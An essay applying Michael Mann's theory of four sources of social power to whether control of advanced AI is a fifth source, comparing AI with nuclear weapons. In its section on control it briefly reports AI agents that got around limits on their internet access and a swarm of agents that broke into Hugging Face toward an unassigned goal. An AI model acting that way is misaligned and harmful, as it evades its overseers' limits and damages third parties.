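# Is Control of Advanced AI a Fifth Source of Social Power?

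## What are the four sources of social power, and what does controlling AI mean?

The sociologist Michael Mann holds that social power comes from four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Is control of the most advanced artificial intelligence a fifth source, or is AI a technique that people use within these four?

Whether control of AI is a fifth source of power affects who should check the people in charge of it. Most countries already have some check on each of Mann's four sources: competition law and trade unions for business, elections and courts for the state, civilian command for the army, and often a separation of church and state. If AI only makes banks, ministries and armies better at what they already do, those checks need updating. If controlling AI is a kind of power that none of the four covers, every existing check could work as intended and still leave that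 power unchecked. For example, a competition authority could keep five AI companies competing on price but have no say in what any of them trains its systems to do.

### Societies as networks

Mann (1986), in *The sources of social power*, the first of four volumes on the history of power, argues that there is no such thing as a society, if the word means a bounded whole in which everything hangs together. France and the United States are nation-states, but the churches, markets and alliances their inhabitants belong to have other borders. Healy (2012), in *The Sources of Social Power*, quotes Mann's conclusion that without such a whole, nobody can reduce social life "in the last instance" to the economy or the culture. A merchant in thirteenth-century Florence, for example, lived in several networks at once. His church reached to Scandinavia, his credit to Flanders and England, and his city's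 laws only a short way past its walls.

People enter into relations with others to reach their goals. Mann (2012), in the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A source of power is an organized way of achieving this on a large scale, whatever the goal. The theory does not depend on any view of human nature. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the sociologist Domhoff stresses, quoting Mann, that the four sources come first because of "the particular organizational means each possesses to attain human goals", not because people crave meaning or wealth more than love or sport.

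Possessions such as a gold mine, a rifle or a relic are not sources of power in Mann's sense, because they give power only through networks and organizations. Gold gives economic power where strangers accept it in markets, and rifles give military power when officers, pay and supply lines support the men who carry them. Schroeder writes in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection of essays on Mann, that an ideology can do nothing outside a network or organization. His example is the French Revolution. Mann grants its ideas a world-historical role but thinks their reach beyond France was limited, because the networks of the time could not carry them far and France's defeat in 1815 contained them.

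The state is a clearer example of how a source of power differs from others in its form of organization, not its tools. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, argued that states have no techniques of their own and use force, money and belief, as everyone else does. Yet he counts them as a separate power because only a state lays down authoritative rules from a center over a territory with fixed borders.

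### The four sources

Ideological power comes from people's need to find meaning in life, share norms and take part in ritual with others. Mann's main example is the Catholic Church in medieval Europe. Lords, towns, guilds, monasteries and kings competed constantly, and he argues that common membership in Western Christendom, through ritual more than doctrine, kept the competition from becoming a war of all against all. He originally wrote that Christendom was the one cause he was sure had been necessary for Europe's later rise. In his preface to the 2012 edition, he called that claim wrong and gave competition equal standing.

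Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature. It reaches further into daily life than the other sources, since most people work for about a third of every day. Much of it operates without anyone giving orders, as when the market price constrains a wheat farmer. Organizations with economic power control a function and have no interest in ruling a territory. Mann wrote in 1984 that General Motors "does not rule the territory around Detroit" but does rule the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of its workers, shareholders and customers.

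Mann first defined military power as "the social organization of physical force in the form of concentrated coercion". He came to think "coercion" was too weak a word, because an employer who threatens dismissal and a bishop who cows a priest into silence also coerce people. The 2012 preface instead defines military power as "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence". This covers armies, guerrillas, paramilitaries and criminal gangs. One of Mann's examples of armed force substantially independent of any state is the British East India Company, a trading company with a private army. Soldiers can control everyday behavior only close to where they stand, but the threat of a punitive expedition can secure outward compliance much further away. Mann saw this difference in Britain's Falklands campaign of 1982. The expedition could defeat the Argentine regime, and could do so again,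 but could not give the islands a political future.

Political power is "centralized, territorial regulation of social life", and for Mann only states have it. Its most important effect has been to "cage" people within borders. In the nineteenth century, class, religious and regional movements each pressed their interests at the level of the state because they could win something there. None of them set out to build nations, but on Mann's account they ended up dividing twentieth-century capitalism into nations as well as classes. Other sociologists dispute whether he should separate military from political power.

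None of the four exists in pure form. Mann (2012), in *Globalizations*, the opening chapter of the fourth volume, calls them ideal types that form around large institutions such as capitalism, the nation-state and empire. In the Soviet Union, economic and political power fused. Holders of one kind of power can also turn it into another, as when a merchant's loans pay for a king's army. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics, which changes form and has no primary form. So the fact that an AI company has shareholders or sells to governments doesn't show whether control of advanced AI is a fifth source.

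### Kinds of power, and how new networks arise

Mann distinguishes distributive power, which some people hold over others, from collective power, which people gain together by cooperating, whether over nature or over third parties. Most relations involve both. Workers and employers, for example, quarrel over wages but need each other to produce anything. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century, which Mann illustrates with the rise in world population from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010. An AI system that speeds up drug discovery adds to collective power. Whether it also shifts power from some people to others depends on who can deny others the use of it.

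Mann also distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers may take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. Mann illustrates this with the Red Queen from *Alice*, who could have anyone nearby beheaded, but whose subjects were fairly safe once out of her sight. In a modern democracy, by contrast, leaders cannot kill or expropriate their opponents at will, but the tax office can assess income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

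Despotic and infrastructural power vary independently, and Mann names a type of state for each combination. A feudal state has little of either. An imperial state such as Rome had strong despotic power but weak infrastructural power. Contemporary capitalist democracies, which he calls bureaucratic, have weak despotic power but strong infrastructural power, and authoritarian states such as Nazi Germany are strong in both. Over the long run, infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has gone up and down without a trend.

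New power networks usually start in the gaps between existing institutions, a process Mann calls interstitial emergence. His standard case is the European bourgeoisie. In a passage from his first volume, reproduced in the blog post *Interstitial Emergence* (2014), he describes how townspeople linked up with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants and began to treat their resources as commodities. They built capitalist networks between feudal institutions rather than taking over feudal society from within, and the old order had to deal with these new networks.

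On Mann's theory, a new network normally becomes a new arrangement of the four existing sources. He writes in the same passage that human beings keep tunneling ahead, and that what comes to the surface is "rival configurations of one or more of the principal power networks". The bourgeoisie, for example, transformed the economic source rather than adding a fifth. AI companies seem to fit this picture, since small research groups grew within a decade into organizations that heads of government invite to summits. Anyone who argues that AI is a fifth source has to show why it would break the pattern.

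### What control of advanced AI consists of

Control of advanced AI is the practical ability to decide what the most capable AI systems are trained to do, who may use them and when to stop them. A legal title that nobody can enforce does not give someone this ability, and an engineer with the right password may have it without any title. The ability has several layers, and different people hold them.

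The bottom layer of AI is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run it. Nvidia sells most of the chips, and its data-center sales were $89 billion in a single quarter (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, August 2026). A few American companies own most of the data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after first-quarter results. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train two of the strongest families of models, rent much of their computing from such companies. Google, which is part of Alphabet, comes closest to controlling every layer, since it designs chips, runs data centers and trains its own models.

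Owning compute gives only limited control over AI. A cloud company can cut off a customer and a chipmaker can refuse to sell, but doing so doesn't let them decide how a model behaves. Their position resembles that of Mann's punitive expedition, which can do harm at a distance but cannot govern. Whether owning compute differs from owning other capital is a separate question.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, keep the weights to themselves, as Anthropic does with Claude, OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra, and Google with Gemini. Other companies publish theirs and cannot then take them back. The published models are somewhat weaker, so anyone with enough compute can run a model not far behind the frontier. On the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis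 compiles from several benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, claimed 46.3 for its own open model, ahead of the other open models in the comparison it cited.

Training is the layer where an AI company's managers and research staff decide what a system will be good at, what it will refuse and whose instructions it will follow. Outsiders have some influence through regulation or as paying customers, but at the frontier nobody outside the company chooses the training data or the behavior that training rewards.

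Access means deciding who may use the finished system and on what terms. Developers' power over others is easiest to see here. After SpaceX, a rival of OpenAI, bought Cursor, which makes a programming tool built on other firms' models, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it intended to end Cursor's use of its models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI also reserves the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers.

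That leaves the ability to stop a system, which covers halting a training run, withdrawing a model and shutting down copies already running. Developers have this ability too. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) got around the limits on its internet access. Governments also have a claim to this ability, but the accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and has no legal force. A state that wanted to halt an unwilling company would probably use a court order or the police, which is ordinary political power.

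A list of who can stop a system also makes that ability look more complete than it is. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). For a week, the company had the authority to shut the agents down but did not know it needed to. If control means practical ability, OpenAI's control was incomplete that week, and no rival or government had the control it lacked.

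### Means, actor and source

Three claims about AI and power sound alike and need different evidence.

One claim is that AI is a means of power. A tax office can use it to find undeclared income, an army to choose targets, and a political party to write letters to voters. Hardly anyone denies this, and it could be true whether there are four sources of social power or five.

Another claim is that AI is an actor that wields power itself. The July attack gives this some support, because the agents worked together toward a goal that nobody had assigned them. But an actor is not a source of power. A general wields military power without being a separate source of it. AI systems that pursued their own goals might do so through trade, persuasion or force, all of which Mann's four sources would cover.

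The last claim is that control of AI is a source of power, meaning that the people who decide what these systems do form a network with its own organizational means, distinct from military command, ownership of firms, state authority and ideological influence. This can be true even if every AI system is perfectly obedient. It may even require a fair degree of obedience, because people have less to control if a system escapes them. Supporting the claim that there is a fifth source therefore requires evidence about who can get others to do things by deciding how the most capable systems behave, and whether those people could have got the same result with money, law, arms or belief. Evidence that AI is clever or dangerous, or that it has begun to act on its own, does little to support the claim.

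## What makes a source of power separate from the others?

Mann never published a list of conditions that a source of power has to meet. But he had to defend military power, one of his four sources, against colleagues who thought it should not count as a separate source, and his defense shows what he took the conditions to be. Most social theorists before him worked with three kinds of power. The Marxists he taught as a young lecturer wrote of economic, ideological and political levels, and Max Weber wrote of class, status and party. Neither scheme treated military power as a separate kind. Schroeder calls its separation the most distinctive part of Mann's model, and a contentious one.

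Mann came to the idea through politics. Many of his friends on the left explained the nuclear arms race as a product of the struggle between capitalism and communism, but he thought it had more in common with earlier rivalries between great powers. He took encouragement from historical data on states. Mann (2013), in *The rise of the modern state*, a chapter from the second volume of his history, finds that military activities dominated the work of states in 1760 and still took half of their resources in 1910. He thinks sociologists lost interest in armies because of the long peace in the West after 1945. His opponents could accept all of this, because an army can be very important and still be only the state's largest department.

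### The objections of Anderson and Poggi

In his 2012 preface, Mann reports an objection from the British historian Perry Anderson that the state has no form of power of its own, only a mixture of force and belief. If Anderson is right, Mann's political source reduces to two of the others, and political power is no longer distinct from military power. Mann answers that the same argument would rule out economic power as a separate source, since landlords also relied on force and belief to control their peasants. If someone replies that landlords at least owned the land, Mann argues that sovereignty backed by law gives those who control a state a kind of ownership of social relations inside its borders.

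Anderson also wrote that political regulation is hardly conceivable without armed force, tax revenue and legitimacy. Mann accepts this. He holds that human groups tried to prevent states from forming for more than 90 percent of their time on earth, and that states arose only where ideological, economic and military power combined in particular ways. Once states existed, they had what he calls emergent properties, effects that none of the ingredients had separately, chiefly the caging of social life within borders. So a power can grow entirely out of the other sources and still become a separate one, and a newer candidate can't be ruled out just because money and law created it.

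The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi thought that physical violence lies behind law, and he associated lethality, fear and terror with states rather than with armies. Mann (1984) describes similar ideas from around 1900, when mainly German-speaking writers such as Gumplowicz and Ratzenhofer saw the state as physical force and force as the prime mover in society, a view that makes an army the most direct form of the state.

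Mann finds Poggi's position bizarre, and points to what governments do when a crowd defies them. Police usually begin with tactics that injure people but seldom kill them. If the crowd stays, mixed units of police, paramilitaries and soldiers may shoot into the air or use tear gas and rubber bullets. The army takes over only if that fails, and then kills as many people as it thinks necessary. In Mann's terms, the sequence begins as political power and ends as military power. This is a good argument against the claim that states are lethal by nature, but a weaker one against the claim that force lies behind law, since Poggi could reply that the crowd goes home at the tear-gas stage because people know the army comes next.

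Stateless armed forces are better evidence for Mann's separation of military from political power. Besides merchant armies and guerrillas, Mann lists most tribal armies, which had no state at all, and feudal levies and knightly orders, which were largely independent of one. He adds that state armies have rarely defeated guerrillas since the Second World War, so stateless forces still matter. Domhoff, following Mann, notes that the earliest states had little or no military capability. The Finnish sociologist Heiskala (2015) finds the same separation in Mann's accounts of Rome and of Western Europe and Japan after 1945, which governed themselves while relying heavily on American forces for defense.

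Mann sees two differences between military and political power even where a state commands the army. Civil and military administrations are normally separate, and military coups show that officers can use their position against the government they serve. Armies also conquer new territory, whereas a state can regulate only the territory it already has.

Mann's feudal evidence is open to doubt. *Interrogations #2 with EOW comments* (Benson et al. 2002) collects students' memos on Mann's first two volumes from a graduate seminar on the state, with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. In one memo, Matt Dimick pointed out that a feudal lord exercised both political and coercive power within his own domain. Mann could call the lord's troops independent of the state only by using a modern definition of political power, which reserves it for a center. Wright replied that regulating a territory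 always requires some link to armed force, as it does to economic power, but that a necessary link doesn't make two things identical. His reply defends the general distinction but not the feudal levy as an example of it, because if a lord's court was political, his soldiers did have a small state behind them. Dimick's objection doesn't affect Mann's examples of tribal armies and guerrillas.

Nazis, Stalinists, Maoists and Catholic inquisitors killed large numbers of people for belonging to a category of enemy, and Mann dismisses their legal forms as phoney. He concedes that political and military power fused in these cases. But he argues that economic and political power also fused in the Soviet Union, and that this is no reason to stop distinguishing an economy from a state. The argument is sound, but it means that no single regime can refute a distinction between two sources. Anyone who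 doubts the distinction has to show that the two are never separate across many societies.

### Five tests

These replies imply four tests of a separate source. The tests are reconstructed from Mann's arguments, which he never sets out as a list. A fifth test, that the power cannot be obtained through the other four sources, is added here to judge candidates newer than his four.

| Test | What has to be true | How military power does |
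|---|---|---|
| Own form | People use a way of organizing others that no other source has | Concentrated lethal violence |
| Own holders | Its holders can be different people from the holders of the other sources, and can act against them | Guerrilla leaders, officers who stage coups |
| Own causes | Its own earlier condition explains most of its development | New ways of fighting arise mainly to counter older ones |
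| Own effects | It changes the other sources in ways they would not have changed by themselves | On Mann's account, communism and fascism would have stayed unimportant without the two world wars |
| Not obtainable through the other four | People rich in the other four still have to build it or deal with those who have it | A ruler with money and law still needs soldiers who obey |

The most important criterion for a separate source is that it has its own form of organization, because Mann defines sources by their organizational means. This also affects how to read the test of whether a source has its own holders. Wright gives the example of a state that capitalists run entirely for their own benefit. He argues that political power would still be separate, because regulating a territory well takes different work from investing capital well. One group can therefore hold two sources without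 merging them. A source passes the test if its holders could be different people from those who hold the others, and the best evidence is a time or place where they were.

The test of own causes comes from the 2012 preface, where Mann writes that, other things being equal, a source's development is caused mostly by its own earlier condition. Historians explaining the Industrial Revolution look first at late agrarian economies, and those explaining Luther's theology look first at disputes within the Catholic Church, even though his doctrines became important to world history only through their links to capitalism and to shifts in power between states. One source usually draws only peripheral things from another. Cavalry needed ample grassland and cannon needed an iron industry, but that doesn't make an army an economic organization. Likewise, the great cost of training AI models doesn't show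 that control of them is just economic power.

Historians can still disagree about the main causes. Another student in the seminar, Matt Nichter, cited the historian Robert Brenner, who argues that feudal property relations gave lords an incentive to make war and seize land. If Brenner is right, medieval warfare followed from the economy, and military power fails the test for that period. Mann believes that warfare had independent military and monarchical causes. Wright called this a genuine debate rather than a quarrel over words. He also set out Mann's main counterargument, which concerns a later period. Mann argues that capitalism left to itself would have produced a transnational order, but military competition and territorial rule created a division into nation-states, which changed how capitalism developed.

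Having its own effects is the easiest test for a possible source of power to pass, so it is the least informative. Mann names literacy, coinage and fossil fuel among the innovations that have extended what people can do together, but he doesn't count any of them as a source of power. Oil does fairly well on holders, causes and effects, because the industry has its own owners and engineers, its methods develop largely from earlier ones, and it has transformed both war and government. But it fails on form, because oil companies organize people through wages, contracts and markets, as other firms do. It also fails on obtainability, because a government can nationalize an oilfield and hire the engineers who already work there. Cases like this are the reason for adding obtainability as the fifth test.

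### Why convertibility proves nothing

Every source of power can be converted into the others, as Domhoff's comparison with energy implies, so convertibility can't show whether a source is separate. If the head of an AI company can turn control of a model into profit, votes or weapons, that doesn't make the control a separate source, because the owner of a gold mine can do the same with gold. Nor does an investor's ability to buy the company show that control of the model isn't a separate source.

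The fifth test therefore can't require that money never buys the power in question, because military power would then fail it. A city council that hires mercenaries buys military power, but only for as long as their captain obeys. He still holds a power that the council's money doesn't replace. If he turns his men on the city, the council can't stop him with its contract or its treasury unless it finds other soldiers to fight him.

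A factory with only one possible supplier of a vital part also depends on someone it cannot replace, but that supplier's monopoly is ordinary economic power, which competition authorities exist to restrain. The captain gets his way by threatening to kill people, whereas the monopolist does so by threatening not to sell. A candidate that does well on obtainability alone may be only a scarce good, so it also needs support from the test of own form.

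### The police as a hard case

Police officers carry weapons, wear uniforms, obey ranks and sometimes kill, and in a modern state they answer to the same government as the army. A student in Wright's seminar wrote that the distinction between political and military power is awkward for people who live in modern nation-states. Wright disagreed, because an organization that wields force can be subordinate to one that regulates territory while each keeps its own basis of power. This argument puts soldiers under military power, but the police might belong with the soldiers, with the tax office under political power, or in a category of their own.

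Police are organized the way the state is. They enforce rules across a territory, and an arrest normally leads to a judge, who can release the suspect. Most of the force they use is brief and not lethal, and courts can review it. Everyday policing is neither concentrated nor deadly, and Mann's definition of military power requires violence that is both.

Police chiefs come closer to being separate holders of power. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 to 1972, kept files on politicians, and several presidents hesitated to dismiss him. Still, Congress funded his office, and a president could remove him from it. He could embarrass a government but could not replace it the way military officers do in a coup.

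The police do worse on causes. They developed partly on their own, since techniques such as fingerprinting spread from one force to another. But modern forces grew mainly because governments took on more responsibility for keeping order in growing cities. The police also fail on obtainability, because any government with a legislature and tax revenue can create a force, as Parliament did by statute with London's Metropolitan Police in 1829. Their effects are large, since few shops open where nobody stops looting, but those effects are already part of the state's infrastructural power.

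The police are therefore an arm of political power, but they exercise military power if a government forms them into armed units and sends them to kill a category of people. Mann's account of crowd control shows that the boundary between the two kinds of power is gradual, so a candidate can do well on some tests and only partly pass others.

### Is the number four a discovery or a choice?

Mann has described his list of sources in different ways. In the 2012 preface, he calls it "more of a model than a hard theory", a way of looking at the world and a reminder to consider all four sources. He supposes that Weber would have found four types too limiting. But in *The sources of social power revisited*, a reply to his critics, Mann (2006) agrees that his sources are not abstractions, because they consist of real networks of people and their emergent properties give them some causal autonomy.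 He contrasts them with the economic, cultural, political and social forms of power in the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, which are resources that individuals hold. Schroeder reads Mann as taking a middle position, in which the types of power are neither constructs that a scholar imposes on reality nor a reality apart from human beings.

If the list is only a model, people can add to it. In Wright's seminar, Shamus Khan suggested that if the four sources are just varieties of a more general thing called power, there is no reason to assume they are the only ones. Another student thought the list missed networks that emerged in modern times, beginning with civil society. Wright described the four as a typology of the means that organizations use, and Mann's book as a "conceptual menu" for building explanations. Heiskala has since proposed a longer list of sources.

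Each added source makes the classification more complicated. César Rodríguez, also in the seminar, warned that a classification as complicated as the world it describes has little theoretical value. Wright thought Mann avoided this problem, since four sources is a fairly short list for explaining the whole of human history. Military power belongs on the list because it explains something that shorter lists had missed. Mann complains that without it, scholars treat modern wars as interludes in the development of capitalism and overlook how much those wars changed.

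Mann did not count diplomacy as a separate source of power, though it had a respectable claim to be one. Diplomacy has its own rules, and Schroeder describes how diplomats' shared norms helped keep rivalry between states fairly peaceful between 1815 and 1880. Mann kept his list at four sources because the existing ones already covered what diplomats did. He classed war, threats and alliances as "hard" geopolitics, which extends military power, and negotiated agreements on matters such as trade, law and education as "soft" geopolitics, which extends political power.

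The number four is partly a choice, but not an arbitrary one, because the networks exist whatever anyone calls them, and claims about what they caused can be false. Anyone who adds a fifth source is claiming that a history written with only four would leave out some causes. For AI, supporting that claim would take an episode in which the people who control a model changed what a government, a firm or an army did, and in which money, law, arms and belief explain only part of the change.

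## What do nuclear weapons show about classifying a powerful technology?

The nuclear arms race helped persuade Mann that military power is separate from political power, but he never counted nuclear weapons as a fifth source of power. They can kill more people, faster, than any other invention, and very few people decide whether to use them. Destructiveness and concentrated control are therefore not enough to make a technology a source of power in Mann's classification.

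In *States, War and Capitalism* (1988), Mann distinguished periods of militarism by what war required of the population. During the two world wars, a period he called citizen warfare, governments needed millions of people to fight and make weapons. In the nuclear age they needed a few specialists and a public willing to pay. Mann called the specialists' outlook "deterrence-science" militarism, because strategists and weapons scientists treated avoiding war as a technical problem. Schroeder, writing before Mann's volumes on the twentieth century appeared, expected this material to partly vindicate the separation of military power from other kinds of power.

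The fourth volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, on the decades after 1945, presents nuclear weapons as one reason the great powers stopped fighting each other directly, since neither superpower could win anything worth the destruction. Mann adds in his 2012 preface that wars between states have declined almost to zero since the Second World War, and that civil wars now account for most wars and casualties. The bomb changed what armies were for, but Mann treats this as a change within military power.

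### Form, holders and causes

Mann distinguishes two ways military power organizes people. Hierarchy and comradeship bind soldiers tightly together, while an army controls everyone else within striking range more loosely, through the threat "If you resist, you die." Nuclear weapons extended that range to the whole planet and reduced the number of soldiers an attack requires. But their crews still hold ranks and follow orders, and the threat to everyone else is the same.

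Nuclear weapons have had nearly all their effect without anyone firing them, but fortresses and fleets also worked by discouraging attack, so deterrence is not a new form of organization. Harrington, a political scientist, criticizes theories that treat nuclear weapons as a source of security, and draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt. Arendt held that power arises when people act together, whereas violence depends on implements. In her terms, the bomb gives its owner a means of violence but no power. Mann does count organized violence as power, but on his view too, a warhead in a bunker does not organize anyone.

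Nuclear weapons also have no group of holders separate from states. Nine states have them, and no company or stateless movement ever has. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had well over a thousand strategic warheads on its soil, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and by 1996 Ukraine had given up the warheads. The scientists who built the bomb didn't control it either. In July 1945, about seventy of them signed a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms, but the petition never reached President Truman. A general who seized a missile base would be a separate holder, but his power would be military, just as if he had seized a tank regiment.

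Nuclear weapons also had mostly military causes. Chemists at a research institute in Berlin discovered fission, much as ironmasters made cannon possible, but the American government built the bomb because it was at war and feared that Germany would get one first. After that, the United States and the Soviet Union each developed new weapons largely in response to the other's. Nuclear rivalry did not simply follow the division between capitalism and communism, since the Soviet Union threatened China, another communist state, during their 1969 border conflict. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count two nuclear threats in that crisis.

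A government can also obtain the bomb through the four existing sources. North Korea built one despite its poor economy, and South Africa built six in secret and then dismantled them. Both used taxes, engineers, secrecy laws and an army, which most states have. But rich countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might have to give way to countries that have them. Political scientists have argued for years about whether they do. If so, that would be some evidence that the bomb passes the test of obtainability.

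### Do nuclear weapons make others comply?

Deterrence means threatening someone so that he doesn't act, and compellence, a word coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, means threatening him so that he does. Most scholars accept that nuclear weapons deter attacks on their owners. The evidence that they can compel others to act is weaker, though compellence is closer to what people usually mean by power over others.

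In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

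Nuclear challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other challengers. When nuclear challengers faced targets without nuclear weapons, they succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a statistical model to control for conventional strength, the stakes and past conflict between the two states. The estimated chance of success was 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found no nuclear advantage when they counted warheads or relaxed the definition of success.

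Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are the wrong tool for most demands. A state usually wants territory, hostages or a change of policy. A nuclear strike can't seize any of these, might destroy the territory, and would turn much of the world against the attacker. Targets know this. Britain had nuclear weapons when it told Argentina to leave the Falklands in 1982, and Argentina stayed until British troops forced it out. American nuclear weapons didn't free the embassy hostages in Tehran.

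Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a contrary result with different data. He studied 52 pairings of states in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. On his theory, a crisis between nuclear powers is a contest over who will accept more risk of war. The state with more warheads expects to suffer less if war comes, so it can hold out longer.

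Each side found serious faults in the other's data. On the blog *Duck of Minerva*, Kroenig (2013) criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), an earlier article that used the same list of threats. In 10 of the 29 models in its online appendix, nuclear weapons significantly lowered a challenger's chances of success, which he thought absurd because it would make weakness an asset. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that about 85 percent of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though neither had threatened the other. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues reanalyzed Kroenig's 26 disputes, each of which he had counted once from each side, and found that his result did not hold under reasonable changes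 to the model.

Selection may explain Kroenig's puzzle about weak states. Weak states avoid confrontations they expect to lose, so the threats they do make are more likely to succeed. A strong state's opponents give in early unless they care a great deal, which leaves only stubborn ones in the record. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states had picked the harder disputes and found the reverse. About half of the nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states. But states also choose whether to build a bomb. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* pointed out that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to do so, which could bias any comparison.

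Downes and Glaser go further and argue that neither camp's statistics test nuclear threats, because the statistics compare states that have the bomb with states that don't, regardless of what was threatened. They found ten cases since 1945 in which a state threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons unless another state changed course, and judged about 30 percent of them successful. The plausible successes were the threat to Japan in 1945, the threat in the Cuban crisis of 1962, where both sides gained something, and the second Soviet threat to China in 1969.

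The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026), attributes the mixed outcomes to whether the target saw the threat coming. A government that enters a crisis knowing the risk has already decided that the issue is worth it, so the size of the arsenals doesn't predict who gives way. Japan didn't know that the United States had the bomb and couldn't take it into account, so the imbalance mattered.

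Ten threats are too few to establish a rate. The Cuban crisis also remains in dispute, and the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) accuses believers in nuclear superiority of reading documents from the crisis selectively. Still, the evidence gives little support to the idea that a nuclear state can dictate terms to a country without nuclear weapons. Debs's *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution even about larger arsenals. In its model, a state that gains the ability to strike first may get better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

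Nuclear weapons therefore convert poorly into other kinds of power. They could still be a separate source of power, because ease of conversion doesn't determine whether something is one. But their poor conversion shows that a technology's capability is a bad measure of its owner's power. The United States had an arsenal that could destroy Iran, but that didn't free the 52 Americans held hostage in Tehran. Similarly, an AI model's very high score on a test of hacking or mathematics doesn't show what its developer can make anyone do.

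### Did the bomb change the form of the state?

The best case for treating nuclear weapons as more than an improved weapon rests on their effect on government. Deudney's *Bounding Power* starts from the idea that people need government to protect them from violence. The area a government has to cover depends on the distance from which people can destroy one another. Gunpowder made many small principalities impossible to defend. Nuclear missiles put every country within reach, so no state can protect its people alone.

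Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, warns that a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct. He proposes that states restrain one another through binding arms control, somewhat as the early American states did through their union. He prefers this to a single world state, which he thinks could become a tyranny that nobody could leave. Craig compares Deudney's proposal with a world state that would hold a monopoly of force. Craig also describes a trap in which removing the danger seems to require transforming the international order, but that order may owe some of its stability to nuclear weapons.

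If Deudney is right, nuclear weapons have undermined the main service that political power provides. But his argument is mostly about what states ought to do. Eighty years after Hiroshima, states still tax, police and legislate within their borders, and the nuclear powers have not formed a binding union.

Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, argues in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that nuclear weapons have already concentrated power inside the nuclear states, according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. Under the American constitution, Congress had to declare war and citizens had to be willing to fight it. Some 250,000 Confederate soldiers deserted during the Civil War, for example, and Scarry thinks this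 was a big reason the South lost. A president who can launch missiles within minutes needs neither a vote in Congress nor a large army. Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the bomb.

Scarry's claim about Congress is the weaker half of her argument. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration of war, and both wars needed large numbers of conscripts, so presidents could bypass Congress without relying on nuclear weapons. The Vietnam War supports her other claim, because the reluctance of conscripts and their families helped to end it, whereas a nuclear war would be over too quickly for soldiers to stop it by deserting.

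Some of the damage to democracy may come from policy rather than from the weapons themselves. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren distinguishes between limits set by the nature of nuclear weapons and limits set by beliefs about strategy. She attributes some of the secrecy and the concentration of power in the executive to strategy, which a government could change. But she concludes that no strategy would make nuclear weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy.

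In Mann's terms, the bomb gave presidents despotic power over the decision to use it, since they can make that decision without negotiating with anyone outside the government. It added almost nothing to their infrastructural power, because nuclear weapons don't help a government assess taxes or run schools. This despotic power was also of little use elsewhere, as Richard Nixon's case shows. During the impeachment proceedings of 1974, he told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead", but he resigned that August.

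Deudney and Scarry give good reasons to think that nuclear weapons pass the test of own effects. Passing it does not make them a separate source of social power, because earlier weapons pass it too. Kings who wanted artillery had to raise more taxes, which helped to build the centralized state, yet nobody counts artillery as a source alongside religion and the economy. Mann would say that military power reorganized political power with both artillery and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons clearly pass the test of own effects, but they fail the tests of form, holders and causes, and largely fail the test of obtainability.

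### How AI differs from the bomb

Being dangerous and hard to control does not make a technology a new source of social power. Nuclear weapons are both, and they are still a military technique. People often compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons on these grounds, but the differences between them are more useful for classifying AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Test affected |
|---|---|---|---|
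| Civilian usefulness | Almost none | Large | None by itself |
| Private ownership | None | Companies own the strongest models | Own holders |
| Copying | Each warhead needs scarce material | Weights copy cheaply, but running them takes compute | Obtainability |
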